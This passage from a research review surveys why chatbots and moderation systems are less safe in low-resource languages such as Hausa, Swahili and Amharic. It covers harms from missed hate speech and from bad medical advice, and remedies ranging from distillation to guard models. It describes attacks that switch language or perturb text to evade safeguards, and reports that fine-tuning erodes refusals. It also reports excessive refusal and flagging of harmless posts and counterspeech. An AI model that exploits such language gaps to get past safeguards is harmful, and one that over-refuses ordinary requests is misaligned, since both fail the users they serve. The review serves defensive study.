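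| Safety training that favours high-resource languages | Trained on translated safety data in both groups | Harmful answers in high- and low-resource languages |
| Interference between languages | Trained models on one language or on two | Word prediction and text classification |
| Later adaptation | Trained safe models further on harmless material | Refusals or harmful answers before and after |

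### Pretraining and safety training

Because languages have such unequal amounts of text online, the main training run, or pretraining, is the most obvious suspect.

The best-known experiment is by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and compared five high-resource languages with five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful, leaving out irrelevant ones:

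| Version of the model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Trained on translated examples of safe answers | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Trained further with a reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| The developer's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Each kind of safety training reduced harmful answers more in the high-resource languages, which created most of the gap. In most cases, training still reduced harmful answers in the low-resource languages.

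A shortage of safety data in low-resource languages can't be the only reason, because Shen and colleagues translated the same data into every language. This equalized the amount of data, but the quality probably still varied, because machine translation is less reliable in languages such as Kamba.

One source of the imbalance is the reward model. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that it scores highly. Shen and colleagues' reward model picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Because it couldn't distinguish safe answers from harmful ones in low-resource languages, it could do little to make the chatbot safe in them.

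Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining. To test this, they took a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text and gave it the same translated examples of safe answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. This suggests that more multilingual text makes a model slightly safer in general, but it doesn't show that a lack of such text caused the gap. Training otherwise identical models from the beginning with different amounts of Hausa or Igbo would be more informative.

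English safety training can carry over when a model already knows the other language well. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training on English preferences alone also made models' output less toxic in other languages. The effect could be predicted from how well a model's internal representations matched English sentences to their translations. This fits the pretraining explanation, because a model is more likely to apply what it learned in English to Korean if it represents the two languages similarly. But the study covered only high- and medium-resource languages because its toxicity grader did not support the others.

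A related explanation is that the model's safety features are concentrated around high-resource languages, a finding Lemofouet and colleagues attribute to a 2025 study by Verma and Bharadwaj. Lemofouet and colleagues also suggest that splitting words into many fragments, as described earlier, may make a model worse at interpreting a request before any safeguard takes effect. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly correlational.

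### Interference between languages

A multilingual model has to fit all its languages into the same set of parameters, so learning one can make it worse at another. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured this by training small models on each of 83 languages alone and on every possible pair. Each language had a million sentences. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts missing words:

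interference of B on A = (loss on A alone − loss on A when trained with B) ÷ loss on A alone

For example, if the loss on Welsh rises from 2.0 to 2.2 when a second language is added, the interference is −0.1, meaning the loss is 10% worse. Interference was negative for every pair except Bosnian with Croatian, where Bosnian benefited slightly.

When two languages were combined, low-resource languages were harmed more and did more harm to the other language, even though every language had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that the text available in these languages is lower quality and so harder to learn from. Languages that shared a script interfered with each other less, but belonging to the same family made little difference.

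The training may explain part of the effect. All the small models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on two languages probably saw less of each. But the results also carried over to larger models. A model trained only on Greek identified what a user wanted in 45.8% of requests. Training on a second language as well lowered this to an average of 42.7% if the earlier results indicated that the language causes little interference, and to 40.2% if they indicated that it causes a lot.

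Interference is thus real and could weaken a model's understanding of low-resource languages. But these models don't hold conversations or refuse requests, so the experiment can't show how much interference contributes to the safety gap.

### Safety lost during later adaptation

Developers often train an existing chatbot further on a new language, which is much cheaper than building one from scratch. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which such training made models less safe, even though the new material was harmless. The study included invented languages as well as real ones. The loss of safety matters especially for African languages, because adapting an existing model is often the only affordable option.

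Safeguards also weaken when the further training involves no new language. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a version of Llama 3 8B refused 60.6% of harmful requests before further training on 7,473 school-level maths problems and 16.2% afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found similar losses in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths, computer code and film reviews. It treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill because training on a new task changes the parameters that the skill depended on.

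Each of these experiments compares the same model before and after further training, so they are strong evidence that such training can weaken refusals. They are weaker evidence about the gap between languages, because a model could become less safe in every language without the gap changing. Adaptation also can't explain why chatbots that nobody has adapted refuse less often in Yoruba than in English.

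How much safety a model loses also depends on how it learned to refuse. In the maths experiment, the refusal rate of a second version of Llama 3 8B, with a different kind of safety training, fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. It kept about half of its refusals, while the first version kept about a quarter. A developer who adapts a chatbot to Hausa or Twi therefore can't rely on the original model's refusal rates, and needs to test the adapted version in both the new language and English.

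## What does the gap mean for people who use these systems?

A system that fails in tests harms people only if someone offers it to speakers of the language, it fails on something they actually post or ask, and a person suffers from the result or acts on it. Researchers have traced these steps furthest for social media, where people have died after moderation missed harmful posts. For chatbots, most of the evidence documents dangerous answers but not whether anyone acted on them or was harmed.

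### Social media moderation

For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) interviewed 15 Amharic-speaking women about YouTube. The women reported seeing sexual videos after searching for films, music and, in one case, a religious song. Nigatu and Raji then ran harmless searches and checked the top 50 results for each. Sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules appeared for 17 of 31 searches in the Ge'ez script, the usual script for Amharic, and for 19 of 31 in Latin letters. Among the Ge'ez searches, the name of a children's programme returned the most such videos, with 12.

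These figures don't show how common the problem is, because some of the search terms came from tags on videos that broke the rules. Nigatu and Raji don't claim otherwise, and they didn't compare Amharic with English. But they documented the failure in a product that people use every day.

The exposure came partly from weak moderation and partly from search systems that handle ordinary spelling variation poorly. One woman said that a missing space could spoil an Amharic search, and another said that Amharic words have many possible spellings in Latin letters. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) attributes the exposure to search systems that were optimised for languages such as English and misread harmless Amharic queries.

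Reporting a video often didn't help. Two of the women said YouTube had taken down a video they reported, but others heard nothing or gave up. Nigatu and Raji calculated from Google's 2023 transparency report that 89.2% of YouTube's human moderators worked in English. The report covers only the EU's official languages, so it can't be used to work out how many moderators can read Amharic.

Hate speech has had graver consequences. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, tested three publicly available classifiers on 838 social media posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo, the Ethiopian language with the most native speakers. Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google, supports neither language, so Chala gave it human translations into English. The classifiers caught these shares of the hate speech:

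| Classifier | Amharic | Afan Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, on English translations | 11% | 9% |
| AfroXLMR, trained on Amharic examples | 64% | 17% |
| Amharic mBERT | 56% | Not usable |

Platforms may use better classifiers internally, but they don't publish error rates for Ethiopian languages. In 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen reported that Facebook's hate-speech classifiers covered only two of Ethiopia's six most widely spoken languages.

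Chala describes two deaths connected with such failures. Facebook posts targeted Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, and revealed his personal details. Attackers later killed him, and the case led to a lawsuit in Kenya. In April 2026, automated systems at TikTok and Facebook failed to flag either the harassment of a woman who posted in Afan Oromo or her own posts before she died by suicide. Nobody can show that better moderation would have saved either of them, but in both cases the harm involved posts on platforms that had little protection in the relevant language.

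There are also examples outside Ethiopia. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a Facebook-commissioned assessment, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Thakur found that women who post in Quechua, an Indigenous language of South America, face online abuse linked to their race.

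People who post in a low-resource language can also be disadvantaged when no abuse is involved. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes a Kenyan creator, Pauline Onyango, whose posts in Luo reached almost nobody for months. Her experience alone can't establish the cause, since a small potential audience would have a similar effect.

### Health advice

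In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) reports that the model presented a common insecticide and a rat poison as safe for people to consume when it answered in Hausa, which more than 100 million people speak. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the products as toxic and the rest did not know them.

There is no record of anyone following this advice. Inuwa-Dutse was deliberately trying to make the model fail on a public demonstration site, though Lemofouet and colleagues call the model "deployed in Hausa". The survey also suggests that many Hausa speakers would recognise the mistake. A plausible error about something the user doesn't already know would be more dangerous.

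The model probably hadn't learned the local names for the insecticide and the rat poison. In the published examples, it interpreted the first as a medicinal leaf and the second as a locust. It also treated spaghetti as a crop and gave planting dates. This explanation is simpler than Inuwa-Dutse's, which is that the model put fluent Hausa ahead of safety and truth. Training a model not to recommend poison is of little use if it doesn't recognise the poison's local name.

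In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary medical questions. They asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently graded the answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. Correct answers scored 2, partially correct answers 1, wrong or unintelligible answers 0 and harmful answers −1. For example, telling a patient to stop tuberculosis treatment after two months counted as harmful because the standard course lasts six months.

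Five small models that can run on local hardware scored an average of 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A large commercial model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Graders rated 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers as harmful, but they often disagreed about what counted as harm (kappa was 0.22), mainly over garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. Counting garbled or evasive replies as harmful only in an emergency reduced the Hausa figure to 25%.

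The experiment produced only 128 answers, and service errors removed some of the large model's. The difference between the small models and the large one is still convincing, because the second grader independently found almost the same difference, with Hausa averages of 0.18 for the small models and 2.00 for the large one.

People already use health chatbots in several of these settings. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested three that run on WhatsApp: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a lung-health screening service in India. Their users write in languages such as isiZulu and Afrikaans, or mix Hindi and English in Latin letters. The tests used a language model to simulate these users in more than 5,000 conversation turns.

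The chatbots correctly identified emergencies at first, but some withdrew their advice when the simulated user played down the symptoms. One agreed that it could be normal for a baby to move less at 32 weeks of pregnancy, although the mother needed immediate medical attention. This happened with general-purpose models and with one trained for medicine. Mittal and colleagues did not compare languages, and other researchers have found the same weakness in English, so the result is not evidence of a language gap. The study does show that a safety failure in this kind of chatbot could reach people who have few other sources of care.

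*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI model rated between 21% and 26% of the conversations in each country as high-risk. The most common problems were incorrect or harmful advice and failure to refer the user to a professional. The study doesn't separate the results by language or follow what happened to the users, so it can't show whether someone writing in Hausa was in more danger than someone writing in English.

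### News and education

In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, which compares chatbots' answers in Persian and English. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, asking each one ten times in each language. ADL reports 800 responses, although this design would produce 640.

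All four chatbots were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian, and their Persian answers were less informative. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. When asked about American deaths in the war, Gemini named the conflict and mentioned casualties in English, but in Persian it discussed American involvement as a future possibility.

ADL separates these gaps in knowledge from differences in interpretation. An outdated answer is a clear failure in any language, but it is more debatable whether a chatbot should comment on a derogatory word that is common in everyday Persian, and ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework. The study gives no failure rates, and the researchers read the Persian answers mainly in machine translation, with a native speaker checking 20 of them. The results are good evidence that the answers differed, but they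 don't show how often, or whether anyone was misled. They also suggest that the problem extends beyond the languages with the least text, since there is far more text online in Persian than in Hausa.

In education, the harm is still mostly a prediction. Roy and Roy argue that Bengali speakers who learn programming with AI have to make sense of the code and an English explanation at the same time. They cite an experiment in which 294 students learned less from material in a foreign language than in their own. But that experiment did not involve an AI tutor, and current chatbots can reply in Bengali. The harm now depends on how good those replies are, which Roy and Roy didn't test.

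Roy and Roy have stronger evidence on access. Only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in urban areas, and 9.2% of households own a computer. An online tutor would exclude most rural learners, however good its Bengali was. They therefore recommend tools that work offline, which for now usually means small models.

### A small local model or a large multilingual one?

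An organisation that wants to offer a service in Hausa or Bengali therefore has a difficult choice between a small model and a large multilingual one. A small model can work offline, keep conversations on the user's device and stay unchanged until someone replaces it. But Lent found that small single-language models were the easiest to fool, and small models did far worse on the Hausa medical questions. A large multilingual model will probably give better answers, but its developer may never have tested it in Hausa, and an update could change how it behaves.

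The Hausa experiment is inconclusive because none of the small models was built for Hausa, and one that was might have done better. The two medical models did reasonably well in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size, and one of them, MedGemma, gave no answer to most of the questions. Oladimeji and colleagues suspect that medical training in English narrowed the models' knowledge of other languages, but they couldn't test this.

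The Ethiopian results suggest a middle course. AfroXLMR, a multilingual model trained further on Amharic examples, caught more Amharic hate speech than the classifier built only for Amharic, and both did far better than Perspective API. However, this approach needs local examples. Chala trained AfroXLMR only on Amharic, and it missed five in six hateful posts in Afan Oromo. Someone who saw only its Amharic score, or an average for "Ethiopian languages", could easily have deployed it for Afan Oromo too.

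The right choice also depends on what the service is for. A small model's mistakes matter less in a grammar exercise than in advice about a sick child. Oladimeji and colleagues recommend against relying on smaller models for clinical guidance in any language in which those models have not been evaluated. This seems right even where doctors are scarce, because a confident instruction to stop taking tuberculosis drugs can be worse than no advice.

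### Unfairness to speakers

The gap is concerning partly because people get a worse or less safe service based on the language they speak, which most can't easily change. All 15 women in the YouTube study also spoke English and had at least started a university degree, so they could search in another language when Amharic searches failed. People who read only Amharic don't have that option, and their experience may be worse than what the women described in the interviews.

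Speakers also do unpaid work to make up for the systems' failures. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopians, most of them volunteers, who check facts, report hate speech or reply to it. They also translate platform rules and report posts that automated systems miss, without the mental-health support that a paid moderator might receive. One said the work "costs time, sleep, attention, and sometimes peace of mind".

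The unfairness argument rests more on the evidence about moderation and medical errors than on differences in refusal rates. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Hausa, the person who asked is the likely victim. But when it answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it would have refused in English, the victim may be someone else, who may not speak Yoruba. Requests about self-harm are an important exception.

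If people demanded equal quality, developers might withdraw from smaller languages, and an imperfect service may be better than none. This is a good reason not to insist on perfect equality, but it doesn't justify letting users believe they have the same protection as everyone else. YouTube, for example, says it enforces its rules consistently across the world, which the Amharic results give reason to doubt.

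### Risk to everyone

The other reason for concern is that a system's weakness in one language can endanger people who don't speak it, since someone with bad intentions can choose which language to use. *Hidden hate* (2025), an exploratory study of TikTok by extremism researchers at ISD, found a small number of users exploiting weak moderation of Amharic to spread hate in European languages.

For chatbots, this argument was strongest in 2023, when the most capable models were also far less safe in low-resource languages. The strongest models have since narrowed the gap, so there is less to gain by switching languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refuses harmful requests about as often in six African languages as in English, and the large model in the Hausa experiment gave no harmful answers in either language.

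Weaker models still have wide gaps, but they probably add less to the shared risk than one would expect from their failure rates. They contain less knowledge that is dangerous, and much of their output in languages they handle poorly is incoherent. Many are also open models, and further training can weaken their safeguards in any language. Closing the language gap in an open model would therefore do little to stop a determined person from misusing it.

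The risk is greater when a capable commercial model has a wide gap, as Claude Haiku 4.5 does between English and the African languages. There is also much less evidence about languages outside the usual tests. Good results in Hausa and Swahili make good results in Twi more likely, but they don't rule out a serious weakness there.

A better system can have a larger gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five moderation systems could tell implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swear words, from harmless posts that resemble hate, such as those that quote it to object to it. Moving from a small to a larger version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, raised the average AUC across nine of the eleven languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, close to guessing. The gap between the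 best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.29, even though no language got worse.

The task may have been unfair to these models, since developers built them to screen chatbot requests rather than social media posts. But the task could be done well in both languages. Native speakers labelled the same posts with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and their accuracy on harmless ones) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

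The shared-risk argument is now weaker for the best chatbots than for content moderation and cheaper commercial models. The unfairness argument has weakened less, because many speakers will use models that are affordable or work offline, and those have improved least.

### When filtering becomes the harm

Treating a language as a security problem can also hurt its speakers. The easiest way to reduce unsafe answers in Yoruba is to refuse more requests in Yoruba, or to stop accepting the language. Either would make the safety figures look better but give speakers less access. Researchers have already measured excessive flagging of harmless text, while the blocking of a whole language is still only a prediction.

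These are some of the results from Sabadin and colleagues, showing the percentage of harmless posts that each system flagged and the percentage of implicit hate that it missed:

| System | English: flagged | missed | Arabic: flagged | missed | Hindi in Latin letters: flagged | missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53 | 61 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26 | 9 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 77 |
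| PolyGuard | 61 | 1 | 69 | 16 | 57 | 40 |

The keyword list contained Hindi words only in their native script, so it couldn't match any of the Hindi posts. It therefore flagged no harmless Hindi posts, which would make it look fair if nobody checked what it missed. PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages including Arabic and Hindi, missed the least hate but flagged more than half of the harmless posts in every language. Arabic speakers faced the highest rate of false alarms and more missed hate than speakers of any other language except Hindi.

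The harmless posts were difficult cases, so these rates would be much lower for ordinary conversation. None of the eleven languages is among the least resourced, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Even so, the results show why making a filter stricter can't solve the problem on its own. A filter that ranks posts no better than chance has to flag about 90% of harmless posts to catch 90% of hateful ones. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted posts that the small Qwen3Guard model labelled "controversial" as flagged, the share of harmless Hindi posts flagged rose from 23% to 68%.

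Chala concludes that missed hate is a much larger problem than wrongful flagging in Ethiopia. This was true of the posts in the study, but 71% of them were hate speech, far more than on a typical platform. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 Amharic posts that were not hateful, or 14%. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform were hateful, the classifier would catch 64 of them at the same rates and wrongly flag about 1,420 of the other 9,900, so more than 95% of its flags would be mistakes.

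The true share would probably be lower, because everyday posts are easier to classify than those in the study. Of the 20 posts that AfroXLMR wrongly flagged, 17 were counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge or correct hate. A community under attack needs these posts most. One volunteer fact-checker told Chala that she avoids certain phrases even when she needs to discuss them, because the system might penalize the post. Rival political groups also report each other's posts, so if a platform responded to its weakness in Amharic by removing whatever people reported, it could help one side silence the other.

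ADL wants chatbots to apply the same knowledge in Persian as in English, but says it is not asking developers to restrict ordinary Persian. A filter that blocked the derogatory word in its study would also block people objecting to the word or asking what was wrong with it.

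## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Several methods have made language systems more robust outside English, and one reduced a small chatbot's failures in Swahili by more than 90%. But these methods can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests or lose general ability, and one attempt to teach refusals made three chatbots less safe. Few studies run a full test, which would compare the same system on harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks before and after the method is applied.

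### Adversarial training for classifiers

The standard defence for a text classifier is adversarial training. Developers perturb some of the training texts, keep the original labels and train the classifier on both versions, so that it learns to ignore the changes. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to Bengali, where earlier work had tested hardly any defences.

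They trained five models to sort Bengali texts, mostly from social media, into positive, negative and neutral. Five programs then perturbed the texts. One paraphrased each sentence, and another translated it into English and back. The other three replaced single words: TextFooler, a similar program called BAE, and a word-swapping program that the team wrote. The table shows attack success rates after three kinds of adversarial training, in percent, averaged over the five models and four datasets:

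| Perturbation in the test | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| Word swap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

Training on every kind of perturbation worked best, but only by a few points, and the team trained each version just once. More seriously, there are no matching figures from before the training. Ahmed and colleagues say this comparison is still under way, so nobody knows yet whether 51.7% is a big improvement or none.

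Their only results without a defence come from a single classifier. Paraphrases fooled it on 13% of texts and back-translation on 14% to 18%, slightly below the averages after adversarial training. The classifier and the mix of texts were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the training did harm, but it also gives no sign that the training helped.

The choice of model affected robustness more than the choice of training texts did. The BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT, a model built for Bengali.

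The German dialect experiment described earlier is better evidence for this kind of training. In it, a classifier trained on text with random spelling changes was more accurate than one trained on the same text unaltered.

### Local safety data

The most direct remedy for chatbots and their filters is safety data in the language itself. Machine translation is the cheapest source of this data, but it can make a classifier worse. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a content classifier for Singapore built with local categories of harm and text in Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, but its developers found that adding naively translated training data reduced its performance. One likely reason is that a translation can lose the insult or threat while keeping the label "harmful", so the classifier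 learns to flag ordinary sentences.

*CultureGuard* (2025) tries to combine local content with large scale. Language models adapt examples from an English safety dataset to each culture, a classifier filters the results, and native speakers check them. This produced 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English, Hindi and Thai, for training a guard model. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the guard model did better outside English than models trained on translated data, and it also worked in languages it was not trained on. But the process relies on language models that write the target language well, so it would be hard to repeat in Twi or Wolof.

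Better data can partly make up for having less of it. The same review describes a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully translated and filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

### Learning from another model's safe answers

Developers can also train a model to imitate another model's safe answers, a method called distillation. *Aya Model* (2024) reports one of the largest improvements from this approach. The original Aya chatbot, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 89% to 90% of harmful test requests in Arabic, English and Hindi. The team then used safety context distillation, in which a model answers with safety instructions in its prompt and the chatbot learns to answer the same way without them. Afterwards, human graders found harmful answers to 4% to 11% of requests.

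When GPT-4 graded the answers in more languages, the rate ranged from 1% in English and Chinese to 10% in Hindi and Gaelic. The training made the chatbot much safer in every language but created a small gap between languages. Shen and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale in Llama 2.

Distillation can also go wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. They trained three small open models on these replies and tested them on MultiJail, the set of translated harmful requests described earlier. All three gave more unsafe answers than before:

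| Model | Unsafe before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase could be chance, but the other two held up when the team repeated the training. Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points.

The last column suggests that "boundary" replies caused some of the loss in safety. These replies, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject, are safe but close to harmful material, and they made up about a third of o1-mini's replies. Training only on plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start. Gemma still got worse, so boundary replies can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the small models magnified o1-mini's mistakes and lost some of their earlier training.

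All three models got worse at school-level maths, losing between 5 and 8 points, and filtering the replies restored little or none of this.

Another risk is that training can make a model more fluent without making it safer, as happened with Qwen in Swahili. At first, 87% of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Training reduced that share, but unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

### Carrying English behaviour into other languages

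Most chatbots already refuse well in English, so another approach uses their English behaviour as the standard for other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, begin by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

reward gap = average log-probability per word piece of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. So a piece of the safe answer was typically 4.9 times as probable as a piece of the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili.

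Training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = (β × reward gap in Swahili − original reward gap in English)²

If the scaling factor β is 1, the loss starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.3. Raising the Swahili gap from 0.05 to 1 would reduce the loss to about 0.3. The English figure is a fixed target, so training has a definite stopping point. A second term penalises changes to how the model represents English requests, which protects its existing abilities.

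Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which they machine-translated from English into six languages. They compared their method with DPO, a common way of training on such pairs. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 failed on MultiJail, counting irrelevant replies as failures along with unsafe ones:

| Version | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
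| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward-gap training | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO helped in English and Bengali but hardly at all in Swahili. Reward-gap training helped in all three and narrowed the difference between English and Swahili from 23 points to 9, although the ratio between them grew from 2.6 to 4.9 because English improved proportionally more. Across the six other languages, average accuracy on a knowledge test fell slightly, from 45.4% to 44.7%, but maths improved.

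In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model without example answers. They use two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both English and, say, Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali request. Training changes only the student, until its probabilities for each next word piece match the teacher's.

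Some words matter more than others, because a reply usually becomes a refusal or an answer within a few words. The method therefore gives each word piece a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's first choice)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight falls to 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on cases where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability.

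Qin and colleagues trained in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in ten languages. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, again counting irrelevant replies as failures. The last column is accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%:

| Training method | Failures in Swahili | Average failures, ten languages | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 21.2% | 48.2% |
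| Imitating safe answers | 50.8% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 53.3% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| rDPO, a version for noisy data | 29.5% | 6.1% | 22.9% |
| Reward-gap training | 14.9% | 11.8% | 47.9% |
| Self-distillation | 4.1% | 2.0% | 48.2% |

Swahili was not among the training languages, so the safer behaviour did carry over. The table also shows why safety scores need to be read alongside a measure of general ability. rDPO ranks second-best on failure rate, but it left the model scoring worse than guessing on the knowledge test.

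Self-distillation can't teach a model a language it doesn't know. Qwen3 8B failed on 94.9% of Swahili requests before training and still failed on 63.8% after one version of the method. Most of the remaining failures were irrelevant or incoherent replies, and only 6.7% of all its replies were unsafe. The method also needs a model that is already safe in English and good translations of the harmful requests. It saves the cost of writing answers, which Qin and colleagues put at $1,200 for methods that need pairs of answers and $650 for imitation.

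Knowledge and maths questions rarely sound dangerous, so these tests could miss an increase in refusals of harmless questions about topics such as medicines or pesticides. The calibrated activation repair described earlier has better evidence here because its developers also counted refusals of harmless requests.

### Editing selected parts of a model

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's parameters directly. It first looks for the attention heads, the small components that relate words in a text to one another, that matter most in each language. It gives the model simple translated tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and measures how much each head contributes to the right answer.

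Next, they train a second copy of the model on harmful questions and answers. The difference between the two copies approximates what makes the second one harmful, and they subtract it from the original in the selected heads:

edited parameter = original − λ × (harmful copy − original)

If a parameter is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the harmful copy, and λ is 1, the edited value is 0.40. The method changes only about 3% of the parameters.

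The edit reduced unsafe-response rates in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu from 25–30% to 10–20% on XThreatBench, the team's own test. On MultiJail, the rates in these languages were still roughly 35–50% after the edit. The size of the improvement on MultiJail is unclear because the study reports conflicting original rates. According to its text, they were often above 60% in low-resource languages, but one of its tables lists rates for Llama 3.1 of 34% in Bengali, 52% in Tamil and 30% in Telugu.

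A version that edits the same heads for every language sometimes made models less safe. On XThreatBench, it raised the unsafe-response rate of Phi 3.5, a small model from Microsoft, from 5% to 16% in Thai and from 12% to 18% in Telugu. The original method hardly changed general ability in any of the four models it was tested on, but both tests of general ability were standard English ones, so the models may still have become worse at Bengali or Tamil.

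Lemofouet and colleagues describe two related methods. Sparse weight editing calculates a change to a small set of parameters without further training, and layer swapping moves whole layers from a safety-trained model into one adapted to a low-resource language. Both reportedly improved safety with little loss of ability. Qin and colleagues had less success with PolyRefuse, which works on a model's internal representations and also needs no training. Llama 3's average failure rate was 22.4% with PolyRefuse and 21.2% without it.

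### Guard models and AfriGuard

Retraining or editing a chatbot requires access to its parameters, which most organisations that use a commercial model don't have. They can still use a guard model, which needs only the text going into or coming out of the chatbot, but most guard models cover few low-resource languages.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guard models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. They started with ten categories of harm, based partly on the work of two experts on AI governance in Africa. The chatbot Grok 3 then wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so a guard model can't succeed just by reacting to the subject. Three native speakers labelled each request. Google Translate translated the requests into the African languages, and annotators checked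 and corrected the translations. Each language has about 2,000 requests, half of them for testing.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of each kind of request that a classifier finds with how often its labels are right. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, random guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Larger models didn't always score higher, as the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma outscored the 27-billion one.

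WildGuard and the Llama Guard models mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones and so would block more of what ordinary people ask. General-purpose language models did better than the guard models. The best open one, a version of Qwen with 9 billion parameters and extra training in African languages, had an average F1 of 90.6%.

Azime and colleagues then trained their own guard model from AfroXLMR, the multilingual model that did best on Amharic hate speech in Chala's study. Their 270-million-parameter model was competitive with guard models up to 30 times larger. A model this small can run on modest hardware, which matters for services that have little money or need to work offline. The guard model still did better in English than in the African languages.

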